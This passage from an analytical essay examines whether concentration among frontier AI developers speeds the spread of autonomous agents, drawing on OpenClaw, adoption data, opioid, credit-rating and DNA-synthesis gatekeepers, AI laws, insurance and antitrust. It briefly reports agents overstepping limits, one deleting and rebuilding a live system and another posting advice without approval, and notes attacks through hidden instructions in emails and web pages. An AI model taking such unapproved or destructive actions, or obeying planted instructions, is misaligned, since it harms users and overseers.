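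People wanted OpenClaw anyway. By early March 2026, users of GitHub, the site that hosts its code, had bookmarked it 247,000 times. Bookmarks don't measure use, and programmers are over-represented on GitHub, but nobody with a large marketing budget was pushing these people towards autonomy. The large developers may have helped by accident, by showing people what an agent could do before they went to the version with the fewest limits. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, the attention Anthropic drew in January with its office agent, Claude Cowork, brought more users to OpenClaw.

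Other companies followed within weeks. By 15 February, the owner of ai.com was advertising a "secure implementation of OpenClaw", which Willison (2026) thought was probably vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name. In March, Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people use a phone to start Cowork tasks that run on their computer, and the chip company Nvidia released NemoClaw, which adds security tools to OpenClaw. Perplexity and the data company Snowflake announced similar products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. In China, Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI launched their own versions. Fast copying needs a visible success and models that anyone can rent or download, but it doesn't need a concentrated market, since many of the followers weren't frontier developers.

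OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February, and the project passed to an independent foundation that OpenAI supports. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on servers, and Mark Zuckerberg had approached him personally. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes his post, in which he said he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use" and that this would need the latest models and much more thought about safety. The Next Web's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* describes the decision as a choice to reach a broad audience quickly instead of starting a company.

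This is the strongest evidence in the story that concentration speeds things up, because the person who had built the most popular independent agent judged that a frontier developer would spread it faster than he could. TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* reports that in October he claimed to have used about $10 million worth of tokens in a month. That is an estimate of usage, while the $10,000 was a real loss. On the same stage, the technology chief of the internet company Cloudflare remarked that not all such spending is useful.

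OpenAI launched Dots about seven months after hiring him. Dots came later than OpenClaw, asked for consent more often and reached far more people. OpenAI would probably have built an always-on agent without OpenClaw, though perhaps not by September. Developers had been selling background agents since May 2025, and OpenAI had its own ChatGPT agent by that July. The case suggests that users and independent programmers created the early demand for loosely supervised agents. Large developers had built the models that made these agents possible, and they later brought the agents to many more users.

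### Open-weight models

Open-weight models limit how much frontier developers can slow the spread of autonomy. If every frontier developer refused to serve agents that act without approval, a user could still run OpenClaw on a downloaded model a few months behind the frontier. Once the weights are released, their developer can't change the default level of autonomy, monitor the agent or stop it.

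Open-weight rivals also limit prices. In the example, a rival charging 30 an hour would expand a three-firm market from 60 hours to 70, or from 80 to 97 if higher demand had already raised A to 127. Huxiu notes that unpredictable bills may push Codex users towards open-source alternatives, and that pressure is strongest for the long runs that give an agent the most autonomy.

But a downloaded model leaves its user with more security work. FitzGerald points out that when one company provides the agent, it handles security for the whole system, while users of modular designs must take on more of that responsibility. Most people don't have the skills for this, and many businesses won't do it. Attackers have already exploited OpenClaw through malicious add-ons and through instructions hidden in emails and web pages.

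Open-weight models therefore speed up the spread of autonomy most among programmers and hobbyists, who are very willing to tinker, and in places where frontier developers don't sell. They speed it up less in offices. They probably affect ordinary users mainly indirectly, by lowering prices and by making frontier developers worry that customers who find an agent too restrictive could switch.

### Adoption so far

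Agent use is growing fast from a small base. The ChatGPT figures in the table come from ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), and the figures for firms come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | 800 million, October 2025 | 1.2 billion, autumn 2026 |
| ChatGPT paying customers | More than 59 million, February 2026 | More than 100 million, December 2026 |
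| Codex weekly users | 600,000, early 2026 | 5 million, early June 2026 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work weekly users | | 8 million, mid-July 2026 |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents | 27%, 2025 | 40%, 2026 |

Only the last three rows concern agents. In July, OpenAI's main agent products had less than 1% as many weekly users as ChatGPT. The share of large firms scaling agents rose by half in a year, but only 37% of the firms McKinsey surveyed in 2026 reported any effect of AI on operating profit. A firm can scale agents without letting them do much alone, so even the share of firms scaling agents is a poor measure of autonomy.

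The jump from 5 to 8 million users is the best available hint that distribution matters. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop program and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. The number of users passed 8 million within days. A startup has no such program to merge its agent into. But the better model came out the same day, and the new total includes a product that didn't exist in June, so nobody can tell how much of the jump came from adding the agent to a program people already used.

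Large customers have often been slower than the developers to embrace agent autonomy. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* explains that the software consultancy restricted OpenClaw on the computers it manages because the agent needs so many permissions. The company doubts it can keep the restriction indefinitely if such agents prove as productive as their fans claim. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office machines. A few weeks earlier, thousands of people had attended a training session on it run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health authority.

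Developers at first allowed for this caution by leaving Auto mode and Dots off by default for Enterprise customers, but they turned both on by default within about three months. Organisations stay cautious for longer when they have to turn an agent on than when they have to turn it off.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of concentration. Models improved, prices fell and investment rose sharply while the market stayed concentrated, so any of these changes could explain the growth. There is also no less concentrated AI industry to compare with this one. Most of the figures come from companies that have products to sell and can change how they count users.

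OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor on 12 November. A study of how Cursor's customers used agents before and after such a cut-off could provide better evidence by showing whether losing one supplier reduces unattended work or just moves it to another model. But it would measure the power of a single supplier rather than the effect of having few suppliers. Comparing countries would come closer to measuring that effect, but countries also differ in regulation, such as the Chinese restrictions on OpenClaw, and in wages and much else.

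### Who chooses the direction

Concentration may affect what agents are for as well as how fast they spread. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish technology that automates tasks people already do from technology that creates new tasks for people. They argue that AI research leans too far towards automation, partly because much of it is funded by a few large technology companies whose business models depend on automation and relatively few workers. They also blame tax rules that favour machines over labour. The alternatives they suggest include tools that help teachers tailor lessons to each pupil or let nurses do more.

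Long unattended agent runs fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's description of automation, since buyers compare their price with a wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo also worry about automation that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, because it displaces people without making anyone much richer. An agent that finishes half its jobs and leaves someone to clean up the rest could be this kind of automation.

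OpenClaw fits poorly with the part of the argument about large companies. Its creator, Steinberger, worked alone and had no shareholders, yet he also chose to build an agent that does people's chores, and hundreds of thousands of people bookmarked it. Startups sell automation too. Perhaps individuals simply want automation from a capable model, though the leading companies had by then trained the models Steinberger used and shaped what they were good at.

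The most extreme form of concentration is a single developer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in 2024 by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if Western governments merged their companies' efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most work people do. Merging would end the race between Western companies, and a project with a long lead could slow down. But pooling computing power might speed up progress, and a government-backed project might alarm China into racing harder. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be easier to guard against theft but a more attractive target. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it would put so much power in one place with few checks.

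The racing model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much alarm a merger would have to cause to raise the risk. In the model's simplest version, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Merging five Western teams into one, with one Chinese rival remaining, cuts the number of teams from six to two, so it lowers the risk unless it more than triples the enmity. The model leaves out Forethought's main objection, which is about what the winner might do with its power.

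In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can make AI spread very quickly. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products, individuals adopting those products, and diffusion through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations, laws and habits have to change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

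On this view, concentration can speed up the early stages, when a company releases an agent and people try it, but has little influence over the later, slower ones. McKinsey's profit figure and Thoughtworks' ban fit the view well. The growth of Codex fits less well, although coding is the field where people can most easily check an agent's work. Defaults may matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. A company that already uses ChatGPT Enterprise can get Dots without a purchasing decision, as long as its administrator doesn't object.

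They also oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands for safety, arguing that these create single points of failure and weaken the competition that produces defences. A flaw in one model would affect far more agents if most of them used that model than if they were spread across fifty. Slowing the spread of autonomy through concentration could therefore reduce everyday harm but make the worst failures more severe.

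### Whether safer agents replace riskier ones

In response, developers can point to OpenClaw and argue that people were going to run autonomous agents anyway, so it is better that they run ones with consent rules, monitoring and a company responsible for security. OpenAI describes its approach to Codex this way, saying the agent works inside clear boundaries, takes low-risk actions without friction and stops for review before higher-risk ones. In March, several companies pitched their products as safer versions of OpenClaw. The entrepreneur Gael Breton called Anthropic's Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and guessed that it did 90% of what OpenClaw did while being 90% more secure.

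The reply is sound for each person who switches, but whether total harm falls depends on how many users of the safer agent would otherwise have used a riskier one. Breton's guess, taken literally, means the safer agent does a tenth as much harm per user. Total harm then falls only if more than one in ten of its users would otherwise have used the riskier kind. If 20 million people used Dots, that would be more than 2 million people who would otherwise have used something like OpenClaw. If the safer agent did half as much harm per user, the share would have to be more than half.

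One in ten is a large share of OpenAI's customers, most of whom would never have installed software from GitHub. But it should be compared with the share who would be using agents by now if the large developers had stayed out. OpenClaw has become easier to install, and ai.com was ready to sell it to people with no technical skills, so some other company would probably have offered the public an easy version, perhaps with worse security. We can only guess how many people would have used it, and developers have an incentive to guess high.

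Some evidence also points against displacement. Cowork's launch seems to have led people to OpenClaw. In August, the foundation that OpenAI supports released a new version of OpenClaw, which still did not turn on the sandbox for untrusted code by default. OpenAI is therefore helping to maintain the riskier agent while selling a safer one.

Business products can go wrong too. At Amazon's cloud division, an agent with misconfigured permissions deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee who followed it gave colleagues access to sensitive data. Both companies had security teams, which most OpenClaw users lack, but neither incident is evidence that large developers' agents are as dangerous as OpenClaw.

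Developers could cheaply test the claim that their safer products replace riskier agents by asking a sample of new users which agent they used before, what permissions they had given it and whether they still run it. If many had stopped using a riskier agent, the developers' case would be strong. If most had never used an agent, the safer product would mainly have added autonomy. That might still be worthwhile for what the product does, but developers couldn't justify it as a replacement.

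## What has made gatekeepers in other industries show restraint, and do AI rules do the same?

No rule requires developers to find out whether their safer agents replace riskier ones. Other industries have also depended on a few companies to turn away dangerous business, and three of these industries have done so long enough to leave a record.

### Opioid wholesalers

Most prescription drugs in the United States reach pharmacies through wholesalers. Three of them, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, control about 85% of the supply, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a staff report on shipments to West Virginia. Federal rules require wholesalers to run a system that detects suspicious orders of controlled drugs (those of unusual size, frequency or pattern), to report these orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration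 (DEA), and to take care not to fill them. By 2005 the DEA had realised that it couldn't keep up by policing individual doctors and pharmacies, so it turned to the wholesalers, because a handful of companies is easier to watch and each one reaches thousands of customers. The case for relying on a few AI developers uses the same reasoning.

The three wholesalers kept shipping opioids, sending West Virginia more than 900 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2005 and 2016, about 500 for every person in the state. Over ten years, pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people, received 20.8 million opioid pills. Some wholesalers capped what a pharmacy could order, then ignored the cap or kept raising it without properly checking the pharmacy's explanation. Some told the DEA about excessive orders only after shipping them.

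The committee's staff cautioned that their case studies may not represent the companies' conduct in general. But the DEA described a similar failure in Colorado in *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017). It said McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs there between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, or about one in 100,000. All 16 related to a single customer McKesson had recently dropped.

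The wholesalers earned money on each order, while the harm fell on patients, their families and their towns. AmerisourceBergen maintains that it substantially complied with the law, and told reporters that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying medicines and preventing misuse, Legal Newsline reports. Refusing a genuine order can leave a patient in pain, which might excuse some wrong decisions but hardly explains 16 reports in five years.

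The early penalties were too small to matter. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008, when its sales were about $100 billion a year, so the penalty was little more than an hour's revenue. In 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million for similar violations, stop selling controlled drugs from distribution centres in four states for several years, and accept an independent monitor. In 2021 the three wholesalers offered about $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims that they had contributed to the crisis. McKesson's share, $7.9 billion according to FreightWaves' *Drug distributors propose wide-ranging opioid settlement*, was more than 50 times what it had agreed to pay in 2017.

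The $21 billion resulted mainly from lawsuits by those who had borne the cost. Thousands of state and local governments had sued, and the nationwide settlements across the industry could be worth more than $50 billion, Newsday reports. The cases that went to trial had inconsistent outcomes. In West Virginia, one city and its county sued the three wholesalers in 2017, lost in 2022 and won an appeal in October 2025. The ruling left responsibility undecided after eight years and sent the case back to the trial court with $2.5 billion at stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

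When one wholesaler dropped a suspect pharmacy, another often supplied it instead, a problem that fines could not solve. To address it, the three companies also agreed in the settlement to set up a clearinghouse that combines their shipment data, which states can use to prevent misuse. AI developers have the same problem, because a customer refused by one can often move to another, and they have no equivalent pool of information about suspicious customers.

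The DEA had tools that no AI regulator has. It collected shipment data, although the committee's staff found that it failed to use the data proactively. It could also stop a wholesaler from selling controlled drugs by revoking its registration, whereas a frontier developer needs no registration to sell an agent. In an order in the Federal Register (2023), the DEA concluded that it should no longer trust Morris & Dickson, a smaller wholesaler, with its registrations. The company had allegedly shipped nearly 12,000 unusually large opioid orders in just over four years and reported three.

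### Credit rating agencies

S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue about 95% of credit ratings in the United States, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and many investors may buy only bonds with good ratings. Since the 1970s, the company selling the bond has usually paid for the rating, and it can look for another agency if it expects a low grade. Unlike the wholesalers, the agencies had no duty to report anything suspicious, and courts often treated their ratings as opinions protected by free-speech law.

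Moody's earned $887 million in 2006 from rating mortgage securities and similar products, up from $199 million in 2000, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006, 83% later lost it. Investors bore the first losses, and the recession then hurt people who had never bought a bond. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their ratings.

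Credit ratings offer some evidence that gatekeepers cut fewer corners when they have fewer rivals. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. But the industry was highly concentrated throughout the mortgage boom, and the agencies still gave top grades to bad securities.

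Later reforms had mixed results. In 2010 Congress required the SEC to examine each rating agency every year and made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that appear in a bond's sale documents. The agencies refused to let sellers include their ratings, sales of some bonds stalled, and within days the SEC stopped requiring the documents to contain a rating. Frontier developers could threaten a similar refusal, since many businesses depend heavily on their main AI supplier.

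### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order could send a customer the genes of a dangerous virus. Members of their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, estimate that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. They agree to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. The US government has recommended screening since 2010, but no federal law requires every company to do it. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

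Screening DNA orders costs money and slows delivery, so a company that skips it can undercut its rivals. Most of the large companies screen anyway, probably because so few customers order anything like smallpox genes that refusing dangerous orders loses them almost no sales. A company that helped start an epidemic would also be unlikely to survive the scandal.

The arrangement's weakness is that nobody routinely tests it. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the suppliers faced no penalty because they had broken no law. Voluntary screening may still stop careless or unsophisticated buyers, but evidently not those who make some effort to disguise their orders.

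### Why some gatekeepers refused business

| Gatekeeper | Who pays it | What a refusal costs it | Who bears most of the harm | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid wholesalers | Pharmacies, per order | Large orders | Patients, families, local governments | DEA, with a monitor at McKesson from 2017 |
| Rating agencies | Sellers of the bonds | The seller's future business | Investors, then the public | SEC, every year since 2010 |
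| DNA companies | Customers, per order | Almost nothing | Anyone an epidemic reaches | Nobody routinely |
| Frontier developers selling agents | Customers, by use or subscription | Customers who want long unattended runs | Customers and outsiders | Mostly the developers themselves |

In all three industries, gatekeepers are paid by the customers they are supposed to screen, so the source of their income can't explain why some screened more willingly than others. The amount of business they stood to lose explains more. DNA companies could refuse dangerous orders and keep nearly all their revenue, while the wholesalers and rating agencies would have had to give up some of their best customers.

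This fits what frontier developers have done so far. Few customers want help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, so developers lose little business by refusing, and they do refuse. Nearly every buyer of an agent wants fewer interruptions, so restraining autonomy would make the product less valuable. Developers therefore have less reason to limit autonomy on their own, so rules and penalties matter more for it than for dangerous capabilities.

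Checking also mattered, but only when the checker acted on what it found. The DEA had the data but didn't act on it for years. Its 2017 settlement with McKesson was stronger because it put a monitor inside the company and stopped some sales, so McKesson couldn't treat the penalty as a cost of doing business.

The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. A suspicious opioid order stands out by its size, but a harmful action by an agent, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, may look exactly like a useful one. Wholesalers also operate in a closed system where every legal handler of the drugs must be registered, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Opioid victims could point to an enormous, well-documented harm, while someone who loses a day's work to another person's agent may never learn which company's model it ran on.

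The three industries also mostly sold something that was either safe enough to supply or not. Autonomy comes in degrees, and Anthropic's data suggest that asking for more approvals can sometimes make agents less safe. A rule like the wholesalers' duty to stop certain orders would be hard to write for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day. It would be easier to require a developer to show how often its agents harm people at each autonomy setting it sells.

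### What the AI rules cover

The main rules for frontier developers are about what models can do, and they mostly let developers set their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that 12 companies had published by the end of 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protections. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A few cover some form of autonomy, such as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, but this is also a capability. Only the chip company Nvidia bases its risk categories on a model's intended use and level of autonomy as well as its abilities.

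The EU AI Act sets duties for every general-purpose model, such as documentation, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers can sign a code of practice to show they comply. The code asks them to define tiers of risk "in terms of model capabilities" and lets them add other measures, including how a model tends to behave. An annex to the act lists autonomy among the things the European Commission may consider when deciding whether a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

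The act comes closest to regulating autonomy in separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. A system for one of those uses must let a person understand, override and stop it, and must help that person guard against relying on it automatically. This would cover approval fatigue. But the duty depends on the use, so it doesn't apply to an agent that sorts someone's email, however rarely that agent asks for approval. The EU has also delayed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

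Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", according to the text of the law quoted by METR. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition does mention autonomy, since it includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, but an agent that deletes a supplier's records by mistake falls far short of it.

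California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October sales rate. The law also gives companies a reason to leave limits on unattended work out of their frameworks, because they risk a penalty for exceeding such a limit only if they have written it down.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It also requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it focuses on very large harms, but fast incident reports could still teach regulators something about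 how agents go wrong if enough incidents meet the reporting threshold.

Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits, which address the weakness that the MIT test exposed in DNA screening. But an audit can only check a company against some standard. If that standard is the company's own plan for catastrophic risk, the company could pass while switching off approvals for millions of users. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor also has the same influence over it as a bond seller has over the rating agency it chooses.

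On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The president promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and in October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Its provisions concern how companies supervise themselves, so a company could honour all of them and still have its agents ask for less approval every month.

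None of these rules on frontier models limits how much autonomy a developer may sell for ordinary work or requires it to publish how often its agents cause harm at different settings. The rules may still slow agents down indirectly. For example, OpenAI's classifiers for Astra interrupt agents to prevent cyberattacks, and a company with a duty to reduce catastrophic risk has a reason to keep those classifiers on.

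### Liability and insurance

If developers must pay for the harm their agents do, they have a reason to work out how much autonomy is too much, without a regulator deciding for them. Insurance can bring that cost forward, because developers pay premiums before any accident, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect them to avoid paying claims. But insurance also weakens developers' incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem known as moral hazard.

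Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' inspections outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the research. The record from pollution insurance suggests that the size of the accident matters. Insurers send engineers when they face one huge claim, but mostly send forms when they face many small ones. Insurance for rare, large accidents, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance for frequent small spills sometimes made companies less careful or had only a weak benefit.

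Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot making up a company rule. This may change, because insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. Existing policies would also cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe, because they cap each claim at a fairly low sum and almost always exclude damage from acts of war, nuclear material and the failure of critical infrastructure.

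Trout examined whether developers could pay a $20 billion claim themselves, since that is about the most commercial insurers have ever covered for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic has since reported $132 billion in cash and investments. He concludes that ability to pay is not the main problem for claims of about $20 billion. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep that much cash for accidents.

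Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. Competition pushes developers to fix an agent's frequent mistakes because customers notice them. But a developer gains little over its rivals by paying for precautions against a disaster that hasn't happened, since customers can't notice those precautions. He therefore wants governments to require insurance for catastrophes, and he compares two ways of doing it.

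- A broad, shallow requirement would make many AI companies carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, mostly wait for losses to show them how large the risk is, and exclude the worst disasters if the rules let them. Companies such as Google could satisfy it through insurance subsidiaries of their own, which would have no reason to challenge the parent company.
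- A narrow, deep requirement would make only the few companies at the frontier carry $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for them and no in-house insurers.

He prefers the narrow one, and expects ordinary insurers to refuse it. He proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the developers don't. The model is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers, a specialised company with a monopoly on some required cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds.

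Insurers told Trout that premiums for a few hundred million dollars of cover could reach 6% to 10% of the sum insured. If the 10% rate held for $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's sales at its October rate. The premium alone wouldn't change what a large developer sells, but the insurer's inspections and conditions might.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could compare the safety of AI companies, because the risks are new and keep changing. Trout agrees that this is hard but replies that insurers have other tools. Cyber insurers already refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could require particular protections against prompt injection. It could also charge by the scale of a company's operations without knowing how careful the company is.

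That last method could affect autonomy more than anything else in Trout's proposal. If premiums rose with the hours that agents run unattended, each hour would cost the developer money, as in the earlier example where sellers bore a share of the harm. But the insurance requirement he recommends covers only catastrophes. He sees much less need to require insurance for frequent small accidents, because he finds little evidence that companies neglect them.

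That is reasonable when the accident harms a customer, who can leave. Outsiders have to sue, and they face two obstacles. First, it may be hard to prove which agent caused the harm, and Trout himself notes that developers are unlikely to be liable for some harms that arise when many agents interact. Second, the standard of care in most negligence cases is what a reasonable company would have done, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. Now that Anthropic approves most agent actions automatically by default and OpenAI offers to do so, a developer that does the same can say it is following normal practice. Strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, would remove that defence, and Trout thinks insurance works best alongside it.

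### Agreements to sell less autonomy

Developers who don't want to be cautious alone could agree on a shared limit, such as a rule that no always-on agent runs for more than eight hours without a person checking its work. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Courts could easily put a joint limit on agent hours in that category, like the agreement in the earlier three-seller example.

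Felstead analyses four ways in which developers could pause training, and his reasoning would probably apply to agents too.

- One developer decides alone. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, and courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely because they behave alike.
- Developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails a safety test. This carries a considerable risk, because a court may treat it as an agreement to limit output and refuse to consider the safety reasons.
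- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. This still works like a joint limit, but an independent auditor with objective tests would make it easier to persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The White House accord is voluntary, so it wouldn't protect developers from antitrust cases the way a legal requirement would. Reassurance from the federal government wouldn't remove the risk either, because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. A customer whose business depended on agents running all night would have a clear reason to do so if every developer capped agents' running time in the same week.

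Developers could cooperate with much less antitrust risk on standards that don't limit how much anyone sells, such as how agents identify themselves to websites or how an approval request should describe what an action will do. US law requires courts to weigh the benefits of formal standard-setting instead of condemning it automatically.

Amodei's call for government help with agreements between developers is therefore a fair response to a real obstacle. But it applies only to joint limits, not to the default settings each company chooses for itself.
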